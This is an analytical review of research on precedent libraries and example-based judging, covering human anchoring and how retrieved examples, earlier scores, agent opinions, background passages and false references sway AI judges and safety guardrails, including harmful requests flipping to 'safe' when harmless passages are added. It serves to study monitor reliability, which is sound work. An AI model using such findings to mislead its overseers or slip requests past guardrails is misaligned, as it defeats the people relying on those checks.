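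These scores are excellent, but the team reports no run without the memory, so we can't tell how much it contributes. The judges' underlying model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, may have been nearly as accurate by itself. Two other models with the same memories scored two to three points lower. The test also made retrieval relatively easy. Each task in the benchmark appears in 96 runs, one for each combination of 16 workplace conditions and six agents. The researchers kept the test runs out of the memory, but not other runs of the same tasks, so the judge may often have had a very close precedent. An overseer of a company's email would encounter new kinds of requests more often.

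### Correction without retraining

Retraining a classifier to correct it can take weeks. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposed editing a library of safe and unsafe examples instead, an idea that later moderation systems have built on. The system, developed at Meta, checks the prompts that people type into image generators. It retrieves the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones, each with a short explanation. A language model trained to use such examples then classifies the new prompt. Staff can add an example to the library and see the effect within minutes or hours.

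The retrieved examples made no difference on ordinary prompts like those the model had trained on, where the system and the same model trained without retrieval both scored 1.000. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. On misspelled or otherwise garbled prompts, retrieval helped slightly, scoring 0.938 compared with 0.908 without it.

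The benefit appeared when the prompts changed. On an unfamiliar collection called I2P++, the system scored 0.229 with its original library. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples, some or most of them from that collection's validation data, and the score rose to 0.791 without retraining. On garbled versions of the prompts, adding only 212 examples raised the average from 0.235 to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677.

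This is good evidence that an edited library can correct a classifier quickly, but the task may have been easier than it looks. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are captions of ordinary photographs from another dataset, while the unsafe ones are prompts for image generators, so a classifier could tell many of them apart by style. The team also did not retrain the model on the same new examples, so the results don't establish whether editing the library works as well as retraining or is only faster.

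Another of their experiments suggests that corrections work better when they make the classifier stricter. The researchers reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute this to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. A company could therefore make such an overseer stricter with a few edits, but might struggle to make it more lenient. This resistance makes legitimate corrections harder, but it also protects against someone editing the library to get unsafe prompts approved.

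CaseLaw avoids the problem because it counts past verdicts and asks no language model to judge the post. Lu and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, let only some of the 16 retrieved cases vote. Each stored case *i* has a verdict $y_i$ and its own threshold $\tau_i$, and it votes only if its similarity to the new post, $s_i$, reaches that threshold. The system then picks the label $\ell$ with the most votes:

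$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{\ell}\;\#\{\,i : s_i\ge\tau_i \text{ and } y_i=\ell\,\}$$

where # means "the number of". If two labels tie, the one whose voters are more similar to the post on average wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

For a small made-up example, suppose four cases come back for the auditor's email:

| Stored verdict | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
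| Block | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Allow | 0.88 | 0.90 | No |
| Block | 0.84 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Allow | 0.83 | 0.80 | Yes |

A plain count would tie two to two, but the first "allow" case misses its threshold, so the vote is two to one to block the email. Lu and colleagues set higher thresholds for cases whose danger is only implicit, because those cases are reliable only for judging very similar posts.

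They used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They put 40,000 of these in the library and tested the system on 5,000 others. They then simulated a change of policy by adding four exemptions, including one for posts that express sadness without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship, and one for purely legal information. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total.

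The table gives recall, the share of posts at each risk level that a system labels correctly, averaged over the four levels.

| System | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with a relabelled library | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model shown similar cases with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model given policy information but no cases | 49.8% | 46.1% |

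CaseLaw lost about one point, and its closest rivals lost 11 to 13. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what information the rivals were given about the new policy. The model in the fourth row kept its old labels by design, so it was bound to do badly. For the others, Lu and colleagues don't say whether they supplied the new exemptions, relabelled Class-RAG's library or retrained the third model.

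A rough calculation suggests that the rival systems didn't adjust to the new labels. A system that judged every post exactly as before would keep its correct verdicts on the four fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same. On the remaining fifth, it would be right only where an old mistake matched the new label. Class-RAG would fall from 78.6% to between 63% and 67%, and the trained model from 76.6% to between 61% and 66%. The reported figures, 66.1% and 65.6%, lie inside these ranges. This is only a hint, because the calculation assumes that mistakes and relabelled posts are spread evenly.

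The experiment shows that relabelled cases can convey a new policy almost without loss, even when the policy becomes more lenient. It does not show whether relabelling works better than retraining a classifier or giving a strong model the new rules, the alternatives a platform would actually consider.

Relabelling also takes work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. The dataset already contained the new labels, but a real platform would have to find the affected cases. Lu and colleagues suggest using similarity and keyword searches, then having moderators inspect the results. By comparison, adding four exemptions to a written prompt takes a few minutes. A smaller library would need less upkeep but would be less accurate. CaseLaw's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with all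 40,000.

The system still required some training. Before embedding a post, it uses a model called NoteCap, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, to rewrite the post as a structured description of its topic, main claim, style and most suspicious phrases. In a simpler test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, the system correctly identified 88.0% of the safe posts and 85.2% of the unsafe ones. When it embedded the original text instead, those figures fell to 68.8% and 64.6%. The descriptions therefore added about 20 percentage points of accuracy, which supports the older view in case-based reasoning that the features used to index a precedent limit how useful it can be.

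### Consistency

A language model can give different verdicts on the same case when asked twice. Counting votes avoids this, since the same retrieved cases always produce the same result. The description step can still vary. Lu and colleagues measured this variation by describing each of 5,000 posts five times. The five nearest cases never changed between runs with NoteCap, but with three general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, they changed for roughly 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post.

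This is consistency in a narrow sense. A company would also want similar emails to get similar verdicts, and different overseers to agree. Chen and Zhang hoped that shared precedents would make different judges agree more, but their experiment measured accuracy, not agreement. More accurate verdicts are also more consistent with a community's past decisions. That may be enough for a forum, where the moderators' record is the standard, but it helps less when the record is uneven.

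Consistency can also conflict with easy correction. An overseer with a fixed library will repeat its verdict on the auditor's email, even if it is wrong. If staff add cases every day, the nearest precedents keep changing, and the same email might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday although nobody meant to change the policy on auditors.

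## How reference images and other examples anchor human judges

Precedents help judges by changing their minds, which misleading precedents can also do. Psychologists call one form of this influence anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people who estimate by adjusting an initial value usually adjust too little. For precedents, it is more useful to define anchoring slightly more widely, as what happens when a value or example seen beforehand influences a judgment more than its worth as evidence justifies.

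### Anchoring and learning

The last part of that definition makes anchoring hard to measure, because a good example should influence a judgment. Suppose a reviewer is inclined to block the auditor's email, then reads that colleagues allowed five similar emails after checking the register. Switching to "allow" may be sensible learning, but it would be an error if those five verdicts were mistaken or concerned a different kind of file. Researchers therefore can't use a rise in accuracy after good examples to tell whether people are anchored, and have to look at how people respond to wrong or irrelevant ones.

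Even showing reviewers a wrong example is an imperfect test for anchoring. A reviewer who trusts a library of examples that is right nine times in ten will sometimes repeat its mistakes, but may still do better than one who ignores it. Anchoring is clearest when people's judgments shift in response to irrelevant information, or when examples make people less accurate overall.

### Doctors who see similar images

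Some hospitals have tested image retrieval software for doctors that works much like a precedent library. It embeds the new scan or photograph, finds the most similar stored images and shows them with their diagnoses.

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested an image-retrieval system with one experienced dermatologist and eight residents in Zurich. Each doctor sorted 100 photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same photographs again with the six most similar labelled images beside each one. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

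The doctors got 340 of their 900 first diagnoses wrong, and they corrected 224 of these after seeing the retrieved images. They also changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. In 12 of the 20, the new answer was the most common diagnosis among the retrieved images, so the images may well have misled them.

Overall, though, the doctors probably followed the images too little. The most common diagnosis among the retrieved images was correct about 89% of the time, and only two doctors did better than that, so most would have scored higher by copying it.

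Almost 80% of the test images were ordinary moles, so a doctor who answered "mole" every time would have easily beaten the initial 62% accuracy. The doctors' main error was calling a mole a melanoma, which they did 144 times without the retrieved images and 65 times with them. They may have improved partly by learning from the retrieved images that this collection was mostly harmless. This would help with patients from a similar mix, but it would be dangerous at a clinic that sees more cancer. The doctors can't simply have answered "mole" more often, though, because they also missed fewer melanomas, 14 out of 64 instead of 21.

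Gassner and colleagues also report that what they call agreement between raters rose from 0.35 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. However, each doctor saw a different set of photographs, and the researchers calculated a separate kappa for each doctor. The figure therefore probably measures how closely each doctor matched the correct diagnoses, rather than how closely the doctors agreed with one another.

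*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) had a better comparison group. In this study, 36 radiologists read MRI scans of masses in and around the eye. Six radiologists read each of the 48 cases, three with the retrieval tool and three without, and all could use Google and the usual reference sites. They were right 63.2% of the time without the tool and 73.6% with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They took about the same time either way.

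Accuracy rose in 21 of the cases, stayed the same in 18 and fell in 9. In three of those nine, two of the three radiologists working without the tool were right, and all three using it were wrong. With so few readers per case, one answer moves accuracy by 33 percentage points, so chance probably explains some of these falls. Misleading images could explain others, but Rumberger and colleagues did not test how confusing or irrelevant images affect radiologists.

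*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, compared optional with compulsory retrieval. Two radiology residents diagnosed lung disease from CT scans. For one set of 14 patients, they got 10 of 28 diagnoses right without retrieval, and 13 of 28 six weeks later, when they had to use it. For a second set of 14 patients, they could choose whether to use it, and got 15 of 28 right in each of two sessions. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the second set of patients may have been easier to diagnose.

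The residents' opinions of the tool are more informative. They rated its results relevant to 39% of their decisions when they had to use it. When they could choose, they rated the results relevant in 61% of the cases where they used it in one session and 67% in the other, presumably because they turned to it when they expected it to help. An AI overseer that receives the five nearest precedents with every case is like the residents when they had to use the tool, and will often have to read precedents that don't help.

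### More confidence than accuracy

Reference material can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Impact of an online reference system on the diagnosis*, Woeltjen, Niehoff and colleagues (2024) studied 101 patients with rare or unusual abdominal tumours and similar growths. Four radiologists diagnosed each patient from a CT scan, then immediately reconsidered using STATdx, an online library of articles and images. They searched the library themselves, so no software chose the examples.

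All four radiologists became significantly more confident, but only one became significantly more accurate, rising from 46.5% to 58.4%. The least experienced radiologist's accuracy went from 25.7% to 27.7%. The study had no group that simply thought for longer, so the extra time, about four minutes per patient, may account for some of the added confidence.

The skin doctors' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. With the retrieved images, their average confidence on a five-point scale rose by 0.68 for correct diagnoses but by only 0.18 for wrong ones. Similar images with verified labels may give people better grounds for confidence than a library they have to search without knowing what they are looking for. Woeltjen and colleagues suggest that inexperienced readers struggle with such a library because they can't narrow down the possibilities first.

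Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, that even the most similar past case can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable. They want laboratory tests or another accepted clinical standard to confirm each stored diagnosis. In the skin study, a laboratory had examined the tissue for more than half of the images. A company's precedent library rarely has comparable evidence. An old "allow" verdict on an email may mean only that nobody complained.

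### Similar images that support a wrong answer

None of the four medical studies deliberately gave doctors misleading examples. Experiments on checking an AI's labels come closer to testing the effect of such examples, because an AI that is wrong can retrieve convincing support for its mistake.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to accept or reject an AI's labels for photographs. Some saw only the photograph, the label and the AI's confidence score. Others also saw the three most similar images from the category the AI had chosen.

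This method is one-sided because it shows people examples only of the class the AI chose. If the AI mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, people see the three lorikeets that most resemble the bee-eater, and no bee-eaters. They can still catch this mistake because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack. Mistakes about dog breeds are harder to catch, because the nearest examples of the wrong breed may look almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most people don't know which small difference matters.

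Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of picture, with equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. The table gives the results for unaltered photographs.

| | Everyday categories, score only | Everyday categories, with similar images | Dog breeds, score only | Dog breeds, with similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct label | 85.6% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| Rejected a wrong label | 60.8% | 63.3% | 41.7% | 33.0% |

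With everyday categories, people who saw similar images did a little better on both tasks. With dogs, the images made people more likely to accept the AI's label, whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers included photographs they had altered to fool the AI, people who saw similar dogs were significantly less accurate overall (57.2%) than people who saw only the score (61.7%).

Whether this pull does harm depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be the share of its labels that are correct, *a* the rate at which people accept correct labels and *r* the rate at which they reject wrong ones. Their overall accuracy is

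$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

For dogs, the similar images raised *a* by 4.4 points and lowered *r* by 8.7, so they help overall only if *p* is above 8.7/(4.4 + 8.7), or about 66%. This threshold is rough, because the rates come from equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pictures. But the AI labelled about 77% of ordinary dog photographs correctly, which is above the threshold, and the study's own estimate for an ordinary mix also suggests a net gain. On that mix, people with similar images reached 82.9%, higher than any other group and higher than the 81.1% the AI reached alone.

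So the same examples can improve average accuracy and make errors harder to catch. Most of the company's email requests are honest, and precedents that resemble them will usually support the right verdict. But a thief sends only requests that the overseer should block, so for those emails the company's safety depends on *r*, not on average accuracy.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) found a similar result with bird images. People who saw up to five similar birds of the species the AI had named rejected 33.2% of its wrong labels, while people who saw no examples rejected 41.2%. In one case, the AI mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher, and all four people who saw the most similar flycatcher images accepted the wrong label.

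The researchers also tried drawing boxes around the patches of each stored picture that matched patches of the new one. With one version of the boxes, people rejected 53.5% of wrong labels, but they accepted only 86.0% of correct ones, compared with 89.9% for people who saw no examples. These groups worked with different AIs and pictures, which could explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison used the same AI and the same method of choosing examples, and hid only the boxes. Overall accuracy was 69.7% with the boxes and 65.7% without them.

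The boxes show which details in a picture are behind the match, so people can check them. A written reason does roughly the same for a precedent. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, AI judges also gained far more from similar cases with reasoning than from similar cases with verdicts alone.

### Fingerprints and faces

Forensic examiners often work from retrieved candidates too. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The search returned 20 candidates, and examiners wrongly matched one of them to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the two prints were unusually similar. Once the examiners noticed this, they began to think they saw details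 in the blurred print from Madrid that were visible only in Mayfield's.

The prints were only superficially alike, and a search through millions of prints is likely to find such lookalikes. An examiner who already knows the suspect's print may also reason backward from it, looking for its features in the evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the justice system, treats this as a general risk of reference material and wants examiners to record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's.

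The order of the candidates can also affect judgments. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. This is good evidence of anchoring, because the shuffled position carried no information. It is also a reason for caution about top-k lists, which normally show the most similar case first. In real searches, however, the top position does carry some information, and the examiners could not have known the list was shuffled.

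Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar experiment with faces. They showed 149 American adults a security camera picture of a suspect and three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. The candidates were presumably innocent people who looked somewhat like the suspect. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate with the top score as more similar to the suspect (4.21) than those with the middle score (3.58) and the bottom score (3.20).

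The scores did not change whom people identified. Among the 110 who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate. Changing how similar two faces seem doesn't necessarily change the decision, at least when the scores are all fairly high.

In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a piece of personal history. People who picked someone chose the candidate with convictions for similar crimes 51% of the time, the candidate who had served in the military 23% of the time, and the candidate who couldn't have committed the crime because he was already in prison 26% of the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. This is plausible, since 128 of the 149 participants made at least two errors on a six-item attention check.

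It's unclear why the histories changed decisions and the scores did not. A story may be more persuasive than a number. But the two tasks also used different faces, all white men in one and all Black men in the other, and most of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, so they may rely more on other information when judging them.

Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested how someone else's verdict affects people's judgments. Their 195 participants watched short videos of a person walking down a corridor, then decided whether a photograph showed the same person. Before some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good with faces, had already said that the photograph did or did not match the person in the video. The table gives the average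 number of correct answers out of six.

| What the super-recogniser had supposedly said | Photograph of the same person | Photograph of someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| "Match" | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| "No match" | 4.53 | 5.00 |

Only the "no match" statements made a significant difference compared with no statement, helping when they were true and doing harm when they were false. People with better memories for faces were not clearly more resistant to the statements, although only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser.

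The experiment shows that a wrong verdict can mislead people, but it doesn't show that they gave the verdict too much weight. They had good reason to respect an expert's opinion, and nobody told them that the statements were false half the time. A reviewer who reads "allow" on a colleague's earlier case is in a similar position.

### A trial that found no anchoring

Liu and colleagues expected to find anchoring among peer reviewers but did not. They asked 108 researchers to review an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. One group saw the animation from the start, while the other first saw a frozen frame in which the paper's method barely improved on the alternative. After the second group had scored the paper, Liu and colleagues told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

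If the reviewers were anchored to their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the group that saw the working graph from the start. Liu and colleagues measured the difference with a statistic called *A*, the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from that group gave a higher score than one who first saw the frozen frame, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Before the correction, *A* was 0.64 for the paper's evaluation section and 0.59 for its overall score. Afterwards, the values were 0.49 and 0.50.

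The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. If reviewers had kept half of the original gap, the values would have been about 0.57 and 0.55, and even the full gap of 0.59 in the overall scores fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the revised scores don't differ in the direction that anchoring would produce, so a strong effect in this setting is unlikely.

Two differences help reconcile this result with the other experiments. These reviewers were revising their own opinions, whereas the fingerprint examiners and the people judging dogs were responding to material someone else had supplied. The reviewers also learned exactly what was wrong with their starting point, but nobody told the people judging dogs that their examples came from the wrong breed. Anchors may have much less influence on people who have a specific reason to discard them, although no experiment here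 varied that reason directly.

Research is mixed on whether other people's opinions sway peer reviewers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues. They also cite a trial at a machine learning conference that found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

### Agreement without accuracy

Companies often check their reviewers by measuring how often they agree. Shared examples can make that check misleading. Suppose two reviewers each judge 80% of emails correctly, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

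$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Now suppose both reviewers see the same precedents, which point to the right verdict for 80% of emails, and both simply follow them. They agree on every email, but each is still right only 80% of the time. The company also can no longer use disagreement between them to spot doubtful cases.

The three eye-socket cases that every radiologist with the tool got wrong may be examples of such a shared mistake, although three cases are too few to be sure. The studies of skin, eyes and lungs avoided this problem by comparing doctors' answers with a verified diagnosis. Many moderation decisions can only be checked against what other reviewers decided. If those reviewers saw the same precedents, high agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

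### From people to AI overseers

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI models. Most of the people who accepted the wrong dog breeds were not dog experts, and a model that knows the breeds well might be just as accurate after seeing similar dogs. Some of the causes may also be specific to people. Examiners who spend longer on the first fingerprint have limited time and attention, and a participant who misses a date may be bored. A language model could still favour the first case in a list or trust a confident verdict too much, but only experiments on models can establish that.

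The problem with one-sided examples should apply to human judges as well as models, because it comes from how the software selects the examples. If it retrieves only examples of honest audits when the judge is reviewing a thief's email, the judge can avoid being misled only by knowing which detail to check.

Evidence about human judges applies directly to the parts of oversight that people still do. They write many of the verdicts in the library and decide the cases that an overseer refers to them. Suppose the overseer is unsure about the auditor's email and sends it to a human reviewer with the five precedents it retrieved. Those precedents may bias the reviewer toward the same mistake, and the company may then store the reviewer's verdict as a human decision, which later judges have more reason to trust.

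## How examples and references shift the verdicts of AI judges

Material placed beside a case can change a language model's verdict, as it can a person's. Researchers usually test this by having a model judge the same item twice, changing only the other material in its input. The experiments below involve no attackers, though in some the researchers supplied false labels or references to see how the judges would respond.

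### Examples that mostly end in "accept"

Developers often show an AI judge a few solved examples before the item it must judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples matters. The judge, a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B), decided whether another model's answers to questions about short videos matched the correct answers. The researchers used 200 answers from each of two datasets and varied only the four examples shown to the judge. Two people also judged every answer, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

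| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA answers accepted | MSVD-QA answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One accept, three reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two accept, two reject (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accept, one reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| No examples: the human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples ended in "accept", the judge's acceptance rate was above the human rate by 29.5 points on one dataset and 19.5 on the other. When most ended in "reject", its rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate.

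Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. When most examples ended in "accept", the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that people had rejected, compared with 33 to 40 with the other sets of examples. But it wrongly rejected only 7 answers that people had accepted, compared with 30 to 42 with the other sets. It therefore agreed with people on 63.5% of all answers, within the range for the other sets (59% to 68.5%).

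The judge reaches its verdict by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and Ahmad and colleagues think that accepted examples raise the probability of "Yes". They suggest that rejected examples have less effect because they first have to cancel the judge's leniency. Many AI judges are lenient. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that all 11 models they tested called more answers correct than really were, by 11 to 22 points on average. But when the video judge's examples were balanced, it accepted about as many answers as people did, so it shows little sign of the leniency this explanation requires. Ahmad and colleagues also did not record the probabilities.

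The one-sidedness is less certain than the jump in acceptance. Only one set of examples leaned toward "reject", and the one that leaned toward "accept" also contained a different mix of question types. Class-RAG, Meta's filter for image prompts, showed the opposite pattern. Reversed labels easily made it stricter but rarely more lenient. Perhaps examples push a judge most easily in the direction it already leans. Safety training makes a model less likely to approve anything dangerous, and a model that only checks answers may lack this bias.

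### An earlier score for the same item

A judge sometimes sees how an earlier judge scored the item it is grading, for example when an AI agent revises a rejected draft and resubmits it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the judge also read that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before. The researchers drew these earlier scores at random from the range below 4, so they were unrelated to the texts' quality. They collected 185,271 usable scores in all.

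Seven of the eight models gave significantly lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's scores fell by only 0.03 points, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

A closer analysis covered GPT-4.1's scores for two of the texts. The model gave a piece of creative writing 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told it was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw the attempt number and an earlier score. The drop was about the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

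So part of the effect seems to come from the judges learning that the text had failed before. They could reasonably take this into account, since rejected drafts are often weak and nobody told them that the scores were random. The experiment shows that the judges did not score each text independently, but not that they gave earlier scores more weight than real scores would deserve.

The same team tested wrong labels on 441 real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it did. The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, so the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false label for each. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the false one, because 17 of its 167 correct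 verdicts changed to match the false label.

These labels were always wrong, so the experiment measures the harm of bad labels but not the benefit of good ones. Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts eliminated its average loss of accuracy on the second group of messages. The same warning did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it.

### Other agents' opinions

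When several AI agents discuss a question, the judge of the final answer may also see the discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) studied how this affects the judge's ratings. They drew 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four small open models answered the questions after reading six opinions, which were all right, all wrong or evenly split. The same four models then judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, once with the opinions hidden and once with them visible. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged answers from one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

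The researchers summarised each judge's reaction in a single number, γ (gamma). In a slightly simplified form, their model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating}>k)}{P(\text{rating}\le k)} = q - c_k + \gamma d$$

Here *q* is how good the judge finds the answer without the opinions, and $c_k$ is the level an answer must reach to score above *k*. The value of *d* is 1 if all the opinions are right, −1 if all are wrong and 0 if they are split. A positive γ means that right opinions raise the rating and wrong ones lower it.

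| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

For Mistral on TruthfulQA, a γ of 0.64 means six right opinions multiply the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9, while six wrong ones divide them by the same factor. Gemma moved the other way, and so did GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, though less strongly.

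A judge could produce a negative γ by comparing the answer with the opinions. If the answer is wrong, such a judge would lower its score when the opinions are right and raise it when they share the mistake. Guerra and colleagues did not separate answers that agreed with the opinions from answers that disagreed, so γ can't show which judges followed the opinions, but it does show that judges react differently to the same material. The four open judges also agreed poorly before they saw any opinions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

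### Background documents

A judge may also receive ordinary reference text, which, unlike opinions and earlier scores, need not concern the item under judgment. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models, which are monitors that label a user's request or an AI's response as safe or unsafe. Three came from Meta's Llama Guard series, and two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each one. The passages were harmless, so adding them should not have changed any verdict.

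A flip is a case where the guardrail gives one verdict without the passages and a different verdict with them. If *g*(*x*) is the verdict on a request alone, *g*(*x*⁺) the verdict on the same request with the passages, and *N* the number of requests, then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{x : g(x)\neq g(x^{+})\}}{N}$$

On average, the guardrails flipped 10.9% of their verdicts on requests and 8.4% of their verdicts on responses. The responses came from eight language models, including the two GPT-oss models.

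The flip rate counts corrections as well as new mistakes, so the researchers also checked which way the flips went. For requests, 72% went from right to wrong. For responses, they labelled 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. The worst guardrail on requests, Llama Guard 4, flipped about 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those flips were new mistakes. Subtracting the corrections, its accuracy fell by roughly

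$$0.24 \times (0.90-0.10) \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percentage points.

The guardrails also flipped about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests, but only a third of these flips were new mistakes. In both groups, about 70% of the flips on requests went from "unsafe" to "safe". Ordinary encyclopedia text seems to make requests look more innocent, which corrects some false alarms but also causes the guardrails to miss some harmful requests. Verdicts on responses did not shift toward "safe" in this way. Of 200 flips that the team labelled by hand, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", and most flips were mistakes for both harmful and harmless requests.

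A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and even randomly chosen passages caused many. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on what the added text says about the case. Part of it may come from the instructions the researchers put around the passages. When She and colleagues told the guardrails to ignore retrieved text, most guardrails flipped less often. But for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were mistakes.

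### False reference answers

A reference shows the judge what a correct answer looks like, so it should help more than background text. In experiments by Guerra and colleagues, judges rated right answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones without a reference, and 3.30 points higher when the right answer was given as the reference. This was an easy test, because the reference was also one of the answers to grade, so the judges only had to notice the match.

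In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI judges grade when the reference is false. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. The judge's task was to grade against the reference, so it should have accepted "Bing Russell" and rejected "Shere Khan".

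Many of the 13 judges did not do this. On science questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against the reference it received fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The table gives results for general knowledge questions where the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Judge | Accepted answers that matched the false reference | Rejected true answers that contradicted it |
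|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% |

A judge that followed its reference perfectly would score 100% in both columns. GPT-4o usually rejected answers it could identify as false, but it rarely accepted the true answers. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted more false answers, but it also accepted about a third of the true answers that its reference contradicted. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference.

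Judges overrode the reference most when they had firm knowledge of their own, and more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own belief, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, so the judges could grade against a reference. The reference's plausibility also mattered, as GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of answers that matched a false but believable reference, compared with 26.8% when the reference was random.

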